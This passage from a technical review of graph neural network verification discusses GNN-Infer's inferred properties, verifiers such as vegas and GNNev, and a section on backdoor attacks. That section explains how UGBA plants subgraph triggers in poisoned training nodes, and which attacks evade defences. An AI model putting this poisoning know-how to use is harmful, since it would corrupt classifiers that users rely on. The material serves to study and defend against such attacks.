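Numerical outputs can change just as easily. In the earlier example with mean aggregation, node 0 receives messages from nodes 1 and 2 and from itself, and the input (1, 0.5, 0.6) gives an output of 0.4. All the weights are positive, so raising an input never lowers the output, and a solver could prove that the output is at least 0.4 whenever x₀ ≥ 1, x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.6. Adding one neighbour with the value 0 cuts the output to 0.125, adding two cuts it to 0.08, and adding ten cuts it to about 0.03. No positive lower bound holds for every graph that contains the structure.

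### When the structure includes the whole neighbourhood

Some properties do still hold when extended from one graph to many. Nguyen and colleagues don't identify any, but two follow from the definition of message passing. The arguments here and under the next heading come from that definition, not from their papers.

The first case relies on how far messages can travel. After one layer, a node's features depend only on itself, the nodes that send it messages, and the edges between them. Suppose that after ℓ layers each node's features depend only on nodes at most ℓ steps away, counting along the direction of the edges. The next layer combines the features of a node and its senders, which are one step away, so the result depends only on nodes at most ℓ + 1 steps away. In a network with k layers, the target's output therefore depends only on its k-hop neighbourhood.

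This gives a structure condition weaker than "exactly S" and stronger than "contains S". G must contain S, and every matched node at most k − 1 steps from the target must receive only edges in S. Nodes exactly k steps away may also receive other edges, because the network uses only their input features. The network then gives the target the same output on G as on S, so every proof about that output also applies to G. The condition is easy to check from the incoming edges of a few nodes, and the rest of G can have any size or shape.

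The mean example has two layers, so nodes 0, 1 and 2 must receive no extra edges, though they may have any number of extra outgoing edges. Adding an edge to node 1 from a node 3 with the value 1 raises node 1's hidden value from 0 to 0.5 and the output at node 0 from 0.4 to 0.73, even though node 3 has no edge to node 0. In a network with only the first layer, the same edge would not change the value at node 0.

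Graph convolutional networks need a stronger condition. The edge counts of nodes exactly k steps away must also match, because the factor 1/√(dᵢdⱼ) depends partly on the sender's edge count. Suppose that nodes 0 and 1 are joined by an undirected edge and have self-loops. Both counts are 2, and one round of aggregation gives node 0 the value 0.5x₀ + 0.5x₁. If node 1 gains another neighbour, its count becomes 3 and the factor on x₁ falls to 1/√6, or about 0.41. Node 0's value changes even though the new node is two steps away and the network has only one layer.

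The argument fails for a network with a global readout, a final step that combines the features of all the nodes, so that every node can affect the output. Even without a readout, the required structures are often large. If each node receives ten edges and no node is reached by more than one path, a three-layer network needs a structure of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 nodes. The influential structures that GNN-Infer selects leave out most of the neighbourhood by design.

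### When extra neighbours push in only one direction

The second case allows any number of extra neighbours but works only for some postconditions. Under maximum aggregation, an extra message can raise the result or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. In the search network,

max(s₀, s₁, any other states) ≥ max(s₀, s₁)

so the property "if s₁ = 1, then s₀′ = 1" holds in every graph that contains the edge, as long as no state exceeds 1. A visited neighbour makes the node visited whatever else the graph contains. The property "if s₀ = 0 and s₁ = 0, then s₀′ = 0" needs an upper bound on the maximum, and an extra neighbour can break it.

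The same reasoning extends to deeper networks if raising an input never lowers the output of any message or update function. Non-negative weights with ReLU activations are enough to ensure this, and the biases can take any value. Compare the matched nodes in G with the nodes of S. They start with equal features. If their features in G are at least as large after some layer, then every message along an edge of S is at least as large in the next layer, and any extra messages can only raise the maximum. The new features in G are therefore at least as large too. By induction over the layers, a proof that "the output is at least c" on S also holds for every match in every graph. (Each node of S needs at least one incoming edge, which self-loops provide.)

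| Aggregation | Does a proved lower bound survive extra neighbours? |
|---|---|
| Maximum | Yes |
| Sum | Yes, if messages are never negative |
| Mean | No, because a small message lowers the average |

All the rows assume that the message and update functions meet the condition above. The mean network meets it, but its lower bound of 0.4 failed after one neighbour was added. For minimum aggregation, the direction is reversed. In the network that imitates the Bellman-Ford algorithm, the property d₀′ ≤ d₁ + w₁₀ still holds after a neighbour is added, because the addition cannot lengthen the shortest route, but the exact formula d₀′ = min(d₀, d₁ + w₁₀) does not.

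If the postcondition compares the scores of two classes, the difference between the scores must also never fall when the features rise. Trained networks usually have weights of both signs, so an analyst would have to check these conditions.

Research on logic and graph networks uses the same idea. *On the Correspondence Between Monotonic Max-Sum GNNs and Datalog* (2023) relates networks of this kind to Datalog, a language of rules that derive new facts from known ones. The search property that extends to other graphs can be written as a Datalog rule: if there is an edge from y to x, and y is visited, then x becomes visited. The rule applies wherever these facts occur, and adding facts can't block it. "All neighbours are unvisited" can't be written this way, because it depends on the absence of a fact. *Logical Expressivity and Explanations for Monotonic GNNs with Scoring Functions* (2025)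 uses max-k-sum aggregation, which adds the k largest messages. It equals the maximum for k = 1 and the sum when k is unlimited. If messages are never negative, lower bounds extend to other graphs in the same way for every k.

### Learning a precondition from data

GNN-Infer doesn't look for cases where the proof survives. It uses the dataset to learn when a relaxed property tends to hold, and adds what it learns to the property. The added part has to describe the surroundings of a match, which can contain any number of nodes, in a fixed list of numbers. Nguyen and colleagues obtain this list from the network's own first message-passing layer. For each node in the match, they compute

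- the layer's result using only the nodes and edges of the structure;
- the layer's result using the full graph;
- the second result minus the first.

For a classification network, GNN-Infer finds every match in the data that satisfies the precondition and records whether the postcondition holds. It then trains a decision tree to predict this from the three kinds of number. Each path in the tree that ends in "holds" becomes an extra precondition. If the property already holds for every match in the data, GNN-Infer adds no precondition.

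One example is the structure consisting of a single node, i, with the property "if sᵢ = 0, then sᵢ′ = 0". The property is true on this structure alone because the node receives input only from itself. Every graph with at least one node contains this structure, so the relaxed property is that no unvisited node ever becomes visited. The seven-node graph has four matches, one for each unvisited node.

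| Matched node | First layer, structure only | First layer, full graph | Difference | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The property fails at nodes 0 and 3 because both receive an edge from node 1. The first column is the same for every match and can't help, while the second separates the two groups perfectly. (So does the third.) The tree therefore adds the condition that the full-graph result is 0, and the final rule is

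if sᵢ = 0 and the maximum of sⱼ over all neighbours j is 0, then sᵢ′ = 0.

The rule is correct for every graph, although GNN-Infer learned it from four examples and did not prove it. It restores the condition that a node stays unvisited only if it has no visited neighbours, which the edge weights couldn't represent.

This example is unusually favourable because the network has one layer and its update changes nothing. The full-graph result is therefore identical to the network's output. This means the learned condition amounts to "the output is 0", the kind of rule that Gopinath and colleagues warned against. It is still informative here because a maximum over neighbours is easy to interpret.

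In a deeper network, first-layer results may not contain enough information. We can compare the original graph in the mean example, with the input (1, 0.5, 0.6), to two larger graphs. The first adds node 3, which has the value 0.7 and sends a message to node 0. The second also adds node 4, which has the value 0 and sends a message to node 3.

| Graph | First-layer means at nodes 0, 1 and 2 | Final output at node 0 |
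|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4 |
| With node 3 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| With nodes 3 and 4 | 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3 |

Node 3 doesn't change the average at node 0, because its value equals the average of the other three. All the features available to the tree are therefore the same in the three graphs, and every difference is 0. But the outputs vary, because node 3's own hidden value reaches node 0 in the second layer. The property "the output is at least 0.4" holds in the first two graphs and fails in the third, and no decision tree could use these features to tell the graphs apart. Nguyen and colleagues chose the first layer partly to keep the features easy to interpret, but that choice causes this limitation.

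### Correcting a numerical output

For a network that predicts a number, GNN-Infer keeps the precondition and changes the postcondition. It fits a linear regression to the difference between the output the property predicts and the network's actual output, then adds the fitted formula to the property's prediction.

Nguyen and colleagues give an example from the Bellman-Ford network. With the nodes numbered as before, the precondition is d₁ + w₁₀ − d₀ ≥ 0, which means that the route through node 1 is no shorter than the best route already known. On the structure alone, node 0 then keeps its distance and d₀′ = d₀. In a larger graph, another neighbour may offer a shorter route. The corrected postcondition is

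d₀′ = d₀ − 0.99f + 0.00000429

where f is the minimum distance found inside the structure minus the minimum found in the full graph.

Suppose that d₀ = 7, the route through node 1 has length 9, and a route through another neighbour has length 4. The minimum is 7 inside the structure and 4 in the full graph, so f = 3. The uncorrected property predicts 7, the corrected one predicts about 4.03, and the true answer is 4. The regression has nearly recovered the exact formula, d₀′ = d₀ − f. Nguyen and colleagues report deviations below 0.00001 for these properties, so the printed coefficient of 0.99 is presumably shortened from a number closer to 1.

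The linear form works well here because f already contains the minimum over the full graph, which is the hard part of the calculation. In general, the error of a fitted formula is known only on the data, but the margin rule for approximate surrogates requires an error bound that holds for every input.

### The 2022 design

Nguyen and colleagues originally proposed different features for the same purpose. For each node in the structure, they planned to compute the share of its neighbours outside the structure (the "connectivity ratio") and the mean contribution of those neighbours. They would run the network on the structure alone and on the full graph, then train a decision tree to predict whether the target's class stays the same.

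These features suit mean aggregation. If c is the connectivity ratio, the first-layer mean on the full graph is

(1 − c) · (mean inside) + c · (mean outside)

In the mean example with one extra neighbour of value 0, counting the self-loop as a neighbour, this is 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.525, which is correct. But a decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it can only approximate a product through many splits. The 2024 design gives the tree the combined value directly.

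The older features can be insufficient for maximum aggregation. Two outside neighbours with values 0 and 1 have the same mean as two with values of 0.5, but the maximum is 1 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. Using the network's own first layer avoids this problem because the features then reflect the same aggregation the network uses.

The 2022 tree had the advantage that one tree could serve every class property of a structure, because it predicted whether the structure and the full graph lead to the same class. If someone proved its prediction correct, all the proofs on the surrogate about the target's class would carry over. The 2024 design trains a separate model for each property, and each model predicts only whether its property holds.

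### Which guarantee remains

| Step | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining and mining | These structures are influential and common | Scores and counts from the dataset |
| Exact structure | The property holds on graphs with exactly this structure | A solver's proof, within the region it checked |
| Relaxation | The property holds wherever the structure occurs | None in general; a proof in the two special cases |
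| Learned precondition | The property holds wherever the extra condition is also met | Agreement with the matches in the data |
| Learned correction | The output is close to a formula | Measured error on the data |

Nguyen and colleagues call the results of the last three steps likely properties, and assess the classification rules by their proxy accuracy on unseen data. The number of matches can make this evidence look stronger than it is. If a node receives edges from 100 others, a structure with one target and two senders has 100 × 99 = 9,900 matches at that node, all with the same output. These matches are not independent tests, and a few well-connected nodes can dominate both the training and the evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues say that 1,000 graphs can contain several hundred thousand matches, of which they retrieved at most 100,000.

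A solver can't prove that a property holds for all graphs by checking larger and larger ones, since there is always a larger graph. Jacoby and colleagues avoided this problem for recurrent networks by using induction over time steps, but a graph can grow at any node, not only at the end like a sequence. For networks that classify whole graphs of unlimited size, Sälzer and Lange proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a property holds.

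An analyst can still try to prove a likely property for a particular graph by converting the network on the target's k-hop neighbourhood in that graph and checking the property there. The surrogate is then exact again and includes all the neighbours that the influential structure left out, but it may be too large for the solver.

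## What the inferred properties recovered

GNN-Infer's final rules come without a proof, so the evidence for them is experimental. Nguyen and colleagues first tested it on hand-built networks whose correct rules they knew in advance, then on trained networks that imitate the same algorithms and on networks trained on real citation data that contained a hidden backdoor.

### Thirteen known rules

The hand-built networks carry out one step of breadth-first search, depth-first search or the Bellman-Ford algorithm, and together they have 13 known properties. An inferred rule counts as "likely correct" if its proxy accuracy is above 0.9 or, for a rule that predicts a number, its error is below 0.01. Two authors independently judged which likely correct rules were equivalent to a known property, and settled disagreements by discussion. They don't report how often they disagreed.

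| Algorithm | Known properties | Recovered | Rules that only approximate the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 3 | 3 | – |
| Depth-first search | 6 | 2 | 89 |
| Bellman-Ford | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The total of eight counts some rules twice. The Bellman-Ford network reuses the breadth-first-search network to keep track of visited nodes, so it shares all three of that network's properties. These are evidently the three that GNN-Infer recovered for Bellman-Ford. If each distinct rule counts once, GNN-Infer recovered 5 of 10. The fourth Bellman-Ford property is that a node's new distance is the minimum over all routes into it. GNN-Infer did not recover the exact form of this property, but its fitted formulas approximated the minimum closely, with a mean squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁹.

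Depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it can before backing up, was harder. Each node is unvisited, in progress or finished, and one node is the current one. GNN-Infer found that nodes other than the current one keep their state, and that the current node will not be the next one. The published example of the second rule also requires an in-progress neighbour, which is unnecessary. The other four properties depend on whole sets of neighbours. For example, if the current node has unvisited neighbours, the search moves to the one with the lowest priority number.

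A precondition in GNN-Infer can say something about all of a node's neighbours only if a single number already summarises them, as the first layer's maximum does in breadth-first search. In depth-first search, node i has to take priority over the current node's other unvisited neighbours. Those nodes are typically two steps away from i, so the first-layer result at i doesn't depend on them. A structure that also contains the current node could in principle allow the comparison, but GNN-Infer inferred thresholds on i's own priority instead.

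A rule of this kind can pass the 0.9 threshold and still be unreliable. Suppose priorities are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the current node has three unvisited neighbours. The rule "if one of them has a priority below 0.1, it comes next" is right about 90.3% of the time, just enough to count as likely correct. With eleven unvisited neighbours, it is right only about 62% of the time.

GNN-Infer also used priority thresholds in place of the condition that a node has no unvisited neighbours. That condition should have been easier, because the hand-built network computes it in a single message-passing step. Nguyen and colleagues don't explain why the decision tree didn't use the result. They say every rule inferred for the hand-built networks had a proxy accuracy of at least 0.9, but their detailed results give an average of 0.88 for the depth-first-search network's choice of the next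 node.

### Trained networks

The next 33 networks were trained on data from the same three algorithms and had one to three layers, with two to eight features per layer. No list of correct rules exists for a trained network, so these results use proxy accuracy. The last column gives the average relative gain from the learned precondition, which describes the surroundings of a match. All the averages include the hand-built networks.

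| Task | Accuracy of the networks | Proxy accuracy of the rules | Gain from the learned precondition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, next state | 0.953 | 0.977 | 8.3% |
| Depth-first search, next state | 0.999 | 0.950 | 32.3% |
| Depth-first search, next node | 0.978 | 0.934 | 6.1% |
| Bellman-Ford, next state | 1.000 | 0.970 | 35.6% |

The 32.3% comes largely from one network, whose proxy accuracy rose from about 0.30 to 0.79. The median gain on that task was 8%. For Bellman-Ford distances, the learned correction removed 99.9% of the squared error. The remaining mean squared error was 0.003, or a typical error of about 0.05 on distances of up to 32.

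Proxy accuracy measures how well a rule predicts the network's output, whether or not that output is correct. The rules inferred from one breadth-first-search network had perfect proxy accuracy, although the network's own accuracy was 0.63. Proxy accuracy also ignores inputs that fail the precondition, so a set of rules could score 1 and leave most of a network's behaviour undescribed. Nguyen and colleagues don't report what share of the inputs their rules cover.

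The real-world tests used Cora and PubMed, where nodes are scientific papers, edges are citations, and the network predicts a paper's topic. The third column below is derived from the relative gains that Nguyen and colleagues report.

| Dataset and network | Accuracy of the network | Proxy accuracy before the learned precondition | Proxy accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.781 | 0.37 | 0.970 |
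| Cora, GraphSAGE | 0.793 | 0.90 | 0.991 |
| PubMed, GCN | 0.854 | 0.55 | 0.797 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 0.852 | 0.80 | 0.998 |

On PubMed with a GCN, the average of 0.797 is well below the 0.9 that Nguyen and colleagues require of a likely correct rule. When the precondition holds there, the rule's conclusion fails about one time in five. The rules for GCNs also depended much more on the learned precondition than those for GraphSAGE. One possible reason is that GraphSAGE usually gives a node's own features separate weights, while a GCN mixes them with the neighbours' features, so each extra neighbour dilutes them.

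It is unclear how well these scores reflect the rules' accuracy on new data. Nguyen and colleagues define the score as the likelihood that a property holds for unseen data, but they don't describe a separate set of graphs for scoring. GNN-Infer takes the network's training set as its input, and the paper calls the approximate rules for depth-first search likely correct "on the whole dataset". If the scores include matches used to fit the decision tree or regression, they are too high. Prophecy's digit-2 rule had no exceptions in the training data but several on new inputs.

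### A rule that exposed a faulty network

When the correct behaviour is known, the rules can help to find errors. One small GCN trained on breadth-first search had an accuracy of 0.73. For the structure with an edge from node 1 to node 0, GNN-Infer inferred the rule

if s₁ = 0 and s₀ = 1, then s₀′ = 0

with a perfect score. According to this rule, a visited node becomes unvisited if it has an unvisited neighbour, which should never happen in a search. The low accuracy already showed that something was wrong, but the rule identifies a specific mistake.

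The error may arise because a GCN takes a weighted sum instead of a maximum, though the rule doesn't establish the cause. If two connected nodes have self-loops and only one is visited, both receive 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5. A network that has learned to require more than 0.5 for "visited" would mark the visited node as unvisited. Other GCNs in the same experiment reached an accuracy of 1, so the architecture doesn't make the error inevitable.

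A correct rule with a low score can also point to an error. In a GCN with an accuracy of 0.90, two rules that should always hold had low scores: an unvisited node with no visited neighbours stays unvisited, and a visited node with an unvisited neighbour stays visited. This suggests that the network sometimes fails in each situation.

Both examples require someone to know which rules the network should obey. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has written down these rules for most machine-learning problems. They suggest running GNN-Infer on many models to find properties the models have in common, which future models should also have.

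### Looking for a backdoor

Backdoor detection doesn't need a list of correct rules. To plant a backdoor, an attacker attaches a small subgraph, called a trigger, to a few nodes in the training data and gives those nodes a chosen label. The network learns to associate the trigger with that label. It behaves normally on clean graphs, but the attacker can later attach the trigger to another node to get that label. For example, an attacker might persuade a few real users of a social network to like certain pages. A fake-account detector trained on this data may then accept fake users who like the same pages.

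The attack in the tests is UGBA, short for "unnoticeable graph backdoor attack". According to *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025), UGBA poisons representative and diverse nodes to make efficient use of a limited number of triggers. It also makes each trigger's features similar to those of the node it attaches to.

The defender has the poisoned training set and a clean test set, but doesn't know the trigger or which nodes are poisoned. GNN-Infer flags a rule as a backdoor if it meets three conditions.

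1. **It is rare.** At most 10% of the structure's matches in the training set satisfy the precondition, because an attacker who wants to avoid notice poisons few nodes.
2. **It is nearly absent from clean data.** The share of matches that satisfy the precondition in the test set is less than 5% of the share in the training set. (The printed formula divides the training share by itself, but the accompanying text makes the intention clear.)
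3. **It overrides other rules.** When a node satisfies both this rule and an ordinary one, the network follows this rule at least 80% of the time on average.

Suppose a structure has 10,000 matches in the training set and 5,000 in the test set, and a rule's precondition holds for 200 of the training matches and 3 of the test matches. The training share is 2%, which is below 10%, and the test share is 0.06%, which is only 3% of the training share. If 50 of the 200 training matches also satisfy an ordinary rule, and the network gives 45 of those 50 the suspicious rule's label, the overriding rate is 90%. GNN-Infer flags the suspicious rule and deletes the edges of every subgraph that matches it.

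A harmless pattern missing from the test set could also meet these conditions, and the defence would then delete legitimate edges. Nguyen and colleagues chose the thresholds and don't report results for other values. The defence doesn't depend on any proof, because it uses the extended rules with their learned preconditions.

### The "30 times" claim

Nguyen and colleagues compared GNN-Infer with two existing defences. Prune deletes edges between nodes with dissimilar features, and Prune+LD also discards the labels of the nodes those edges connect. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

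| Dataset and network | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD | GNN-Infer | Clean accuracy, before and after GNN-Infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, GCN | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.834 | 0.781, 0.774 |
| Cora, GraphSAGE | 0.996 | 0.981 | 0.985 | 0.959 | 0.793, 0.770 |
| PubMed, GCN | 0.972 | 0.973 | 0.951 | 0.914 | 0.851, 0.852 |
| PubMed, GraphSAGE | 0.942 | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.893 | 0.852, 0.854 |

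The paper's abstract describes GNN-Infer's defence success rate as up to 30 times better than the baselines. This refers to the first row, where GNN-Infer lowered the attack's success rate by 16.2 percentage points and Prune lowered it by 0.5. The ratio is large mainly because Prune had almost no effect. With GNN-Infer in place, the attack still succeeded 83% of the time in that setting and between 89% and 96% of the time in the other three, where GNN-Infer's reduction was about 2.5 to 4 times that of the better baseline. Each entry is a single figure with no measure of variation between runs.

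Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues take this small drop as evidence that the rules isolate the backdoor precisely, and attribute the attacks that got through to the rules' limited coverage. The choice of structures may contribute to the limited coverage, since GNN-Infer may never examine a trigger with a rare shape. A flagged rule could also describe the trigger in a form an analyst can read, but Nguyen and colleagues give no example.

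The baselines were also easy to beat. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* that the same researchers introduced both Prune and UGBA, and that they designed UGBA's triggers to resemble their surroundings, which defeats Prune.

### Stronger defences

RIGBD, a defence by Zhang and colleagues, needs neither conversion nor inferred rules. It deletes each edge with a probability of one half, repeats this 20 times, and measures how much each node's prediction changes. A poisoned node's prediction tends to change sharply when the edge to its trigger is deleted. RIGBD then trains a new network with a penalty for assigning the attacker's label to the suspicious nodes. The table shows how often UGBA succeeded against several defences in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

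| Defence | Cora | PubMed |
|---|---|---|
| None (GCN) | 98.76% | 96.42% |
| Prune | 98.89% | 92.87% |
| Randomised smoothing | 54.24% | 44.41% |
| ABL, a defence designed for image classifiers | 15.13% | 28.60% |
| Outlier detection | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| RIGBD | 0.01% | 0.01% |

RIGBD did not reduce clean accuracy on either dataset. Outlier detection works against UGBA because UGBA's triggers, though similar to the nodes they attach to, are unusual compared with the data as a whole. It fails against a newer attack, DPGBA, whose triggers resemble the rest of the data. RIGBD stops both attacks. Randomised smoothing and ABL both date from 2021, so stronger baselines than Prune existed when Nguyen and colleagues ran their tests. However, smoothing reduced clean accuracy on Cora by 13 points.

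Zhang and colleagues did not test GNN-Infer, and their setup may differ in details such as the number of triggers, so the results aren't strictly comparable. But the success rates without a defence are similar in both papers, as are those with Prune on Cora, so differences in setup are unlikely to explain the gap between 83% and 0.01%.

Later attacks have also exposed a weakness in RIGBD. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that RIGBD keeps the success rates of attacks with subgraph triggers, including UGBA, below 15% on all the paper's datasets. However, SPEAR, which changes only node features and adds no edges, still succeeds more than 60% of the time. The paper's own method looks for nodes whose features don't fit their neighbourhood, which can reveal both kinds of attack. Nobody appears to have tested GNN-Infer's defence against SPEAR, but it would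 probably not work well, because deleting edges leaves the altered features in place. UGBA remains a standard test, and *FedLSG* (2026), which defends graph networks that several parties train together, still describes it as a very strong attack.

### Running time and availability

Nguyen and colleagues measured running times for 1,000 input graphs on a desktop computer with six processor cores.

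| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Explaining predictions with GNNExplainer | About 2 hours |
| Finding frequent structures with gSpan | 10–20 seconds |
| Converting the graph network | Less than 1 second |
| Retrieving the matches of each structure | Up to 20 minutes |
| Inferring and verifying properties | Up to 90 minutes |
| Learning the preconditions and corrections | Less than 90 seconds |

The whole process takes about four hours, and the backdoor defence adds about two more. GNNExplainer accounts for half of the four hours because it optimises a separate set of edge weights for each prediction, which takes seven to eight seconds per graph. Conversion is fast partly because the structures are small, but finding and pruning the matches of the largest structure took up to 30 minutes during the backdoor defence.

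No independent group appears to have replicated these results. The bibliography database dblp listed the work of Nguyen and colleagues only as a preprint in September 2025, and Nguyen's personal website still listed it as one in March 2026. The website links to code for five of its seven featured projects, but it links only to the paper for GNN-Infer. Without the original code, about 20,000 lines of Python, anyone repeating the experiments would have to rebuild the tool from the published description.

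## Verifying graph networks without conversion

When Nguyen and colleagues proposed conversion in 2022, they acknowledged that algorithms built for graph networks might work better in the long run. Several such algorithms now exist. Their main advantage is that they let the edges vary, whereas each of GNN-Infer's surrogates covers one fixed graph. If each of 20 edges may be present or absent, conversion would need a separate surrogate for each of the 2²⁰ (about a million) possible graphs.

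### A verifier that converts and abstracts

The tool vegas, which Wu and colleagues built in 2022 to check the job scheduler Decima, uses both approaches. It unrolls the network on a fixed set of jobs into a feedforward network with residual links, over-approximates the values of its neurons, and passes whatever remains undecided to an exact solver.

Most methods compute bounds forwards from the inputs and use the property only at the end. vegas also works backwards from a hypothetical violation. In one small example, the permitted inputs give a certain neuron a value between −0.1 and 1, while a violation would require a value of at most −1.5. These ranges don't overlap, so the property holds and the solver doesn't have to split on any neuron.

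Decima scores every node with the same small network, so vegas can also rule out several nodes with one proof. To show that none of three nodes can have the highest score, it replaces the ranges of their internal values with one range that covers all three. For example, the ranges −2 to 2, −1 to 3 and 3 to 5 become −2 to 5. If the proof fails, vegas removes one node from the group and tries again. This halved the running time on ten-job queries with at least four candidate nodes.

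Wu and colleagues tested 298 queries about whether a user could get a job scheduled sooner by overstating its size up to 20 times. The unrolled networks had 140 layers and a median of 5,845 activations for five jobs and 10,997 for ten. Forward bounds followed by an exact solver settled 233 queries within an hour each, and adding the backward step raised this to 275. (The paper also reports 257 proofs, 20 counterexamples and 28 unknowns, which add up to 305, so at least one of these counts is wrong.)

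Even with unrolling, the team knew of no off-the-shelf verifier that could handle the architecture without significant implementation work, so they left such tools out of the comparison. Knowing that the input was a graph also helped after the unrolling. Each scheduling decision changes only one job, so vegas can keep its constraints for the others when it checks several decisions in a row. With this reuse, it finished all 55 five-step benchmarks within two hours each, whereas encoding the whole network again at each step timed out on 15 of them.

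### Exact verification with edges that can change

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, present GNNev, which checks whether an attacker can change the predicted class of a node or a whole graph. The user specifies what the attacker may do:

- move each node feature within a given range;
- delete or add edges from a given list, called fragile edges;
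- make at most a given number of edge changes in total, and at most a given number at each node.

GNNev supports GraphSAGE networks with ReLU activations and sum, mean or maximum aggregation. Liu and colleagues say that earlier exact verifiers supported only sum aggregation. In GNNev's threat model, the attacker can't add nodes.

GNNev turns the question into constraints for Gurobi, a general-purpose optimiser. Each fragile edge has a 0-or-1 variable that determines whether the aggregation uses the sender's value or 0. A mean also needs a variable for the number of neighbours, and the solver multiplies this number by the mean to get the sum. GNN-Infer avoids this product only because its edges are fixed.

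Entering 0 for a missing edge is correct for a sum, but for a maximum it is safe only if the values can't be negative. If a node's one remaining neighbour has the value −1, the maximum should be −1, but the published constraint gives 0. ReLU outputs are never negative, so this error can occur only in the first layer, when input features are negative.

### Adding one layer at a time

A three-layer graph network's prediction for a node can depend on every node within three steps of it, and there may be thousands. GNNev therefore starts with the last layer, which involves only the target node and its direct neighbours. It represents their incoming values as ranges and adds the constraints of earlier layers only if needed.

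Suppose each layer of a two-layer network adds a node's own value to the sum of its neighbours' values. The target t receives edges from a and b, which receive edges from a′ and b′ respectively. Every node starts with the value 1, and the attacker may delete one edge. Without an attack, the first layer gives t the value 3 and both a and b the value 2, so t's final output is 3 + 2 + 2 = 7.

One deletion can lower t's first-layer value to 2, or lower a's or b's to 1. In the first round, the solver has only these ranges and the last layer, so it can set all three values to their minimums and also delete the edge from a to t, giving an output of 2 + 1 = 3. Reaching 3 would actually take several deletions, but if the property is "the output stays above 2.5", the first round is enough to prove it.

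If the property is "the output stays above 3.5", the first round finds an apparent violation. GNNev then adds the first layer, so the solver has to use the same single deletion throughout. Deleting the edge from a to t now gives the lowest possible output, 4, so the property holds. With a threshold of 4.5, this deletion would be a real counterexample. Each early round is an over-approximation, so it can prove the property and end the search, but only the last round can establish a violation.

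Tighter ranges make early proofs more likely. Suppose a node has one fixed neighbour with a value from 0 to 1, two deletable neighbours with values from 2 to 3 and 3 to 5, and two possible new neighbours with values from −3 to 4 and −2 to 2. A calculation that ignores the limit on changes puts the maximum between −3 and 5. If the attacker can make only one change, at least one deletable neighbour remains, so the maximum is at least 2. Liu and colleagues prove that GNNev's ranges for maximum and mean aggregation are the tightest possible.

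### What GNNev solved

The table compares GNNev with SCIP-MPNN, an earlier exact verifier, on three-layer sum networks under edge deletion. Each task concerns one node in the citation networks Cora and CiteSeer, or a whole graph in MUTAG (molecules) and ENZYMES (proteins). Both tools used Gurobi and had five minutes per task.

| Dataset (tasks) | Deletions allowed | Solved by SCIP-MPNN | Solved by GNNev | Seconds per solved task, SCIP-MPNN | Seconds per solved task, GNNev |
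|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (2,708) | 2 | 2,708 | 2,708 | 13.9 | 5.1 |
| CiteSeer (3,312) | 2 | 3,307 | 3,312 | 9.6 | 6.8 |
| CiteSeer (3,312) | 50 | 3,305 | 3,295 | 10.4 | 9.4 |
| MUTAG (188) | 2 | 167 | 185 | 111.6 | 37.9 |
| MUTAG (188) | 5 | 106 | 148 | 193.2 | 57.6 |
| ENZYMES (600) | 2 | 491 | 495 | 121.5 | 106.2 |
| ENZYMES (600) | 5 | 35 | 152 | 255.2 | 85.2 |

Whole-graph tasks are harder because every node contributes to the answer, so starting from the last layer doesn't exclude any nodes. To match SCIP-MPNN, the comparison also used a property weaker than robustness, which requires the predicted class to outscore one particular other class.

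These tasks involve graphs far larger than the three-node structures on which GNN-Infer proves properties. The tasks also revealed weaknesses in the networks. In a mean network that detects fraudulent Amazon users, changing only the username length, within the range 1 to 10, changed the prediction for 29.1% of the nodes tested. Some other counterexamples are less meaningful, because adding or deleting a bond in MUTAG can change the prediction while producing an impossible molecule.

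GNNev's answers are exact only for the fragile edges the user lists, and its running time grows quickly with their number. The edge-addition tests included one randomly chosen missing edge per node, or three for whole-graph tasks, so they are weak evidence of how GNNev would perform against an attacker who can add any edge. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a newer verifier, RobLight, outperforms GNNev. RobLight handles only edge changes, however, and can't produce the certificates that solvers like Gurobi make possible.

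Conversion could in principle cover optional edges too, because a ReLU can exactly multiply a bounded, non-negative message by a variable that is 0 or 1. A sum network could therefore have a surrogate whose inputs include the edges, provided the solver restricts the edge inputs to 0 and 1. GNN-Infer doesn't build such a surrogate.

### Following a set of matrices through the network

*Formal Verification of Graph Convolutional Networks with Uncertain Node Features* (Ladner, Eichelbeck and Althoff, 2024) presents a method that gives up exactness so that its running time grows only polynomially with the number of uncertain features and edges. The method works on GCNs with any activation function that acts on one number at a time, including curved ones such as the sigmoid.

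A GCN layer multiplies a matrix of node features by a matrix that describes the edges. When features and edges are uncertain, each matrix becomes a set of possible matrices, and the method computes a set that contains every possible product. It continues in this way to the output. If the final set contains no unsafe output, the property holds for every permitted combination of features and edges. If it does contain one, the result is inconclusive, because the set may include outputs that the network cannot produce.

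The method describes each set by a formula with factors α₁, α₂ and so on, all between −1 and 1. The formula may multiply the factors together, and the resulting set is called a matrix polynomial zonotope. For example, let an edge have strength (1 + α₁)/2, which is 0 when α₁ = −1 and 1 when α₁ = 1. Let the sender's value be 2 + α₂, so it lies between 1 and 3. Leaving aside the GCN's degree factors, the message is

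½(1 + α₁)(2 + α₂) = 1 + α₁ + ½α₂ + ½α₁α₂

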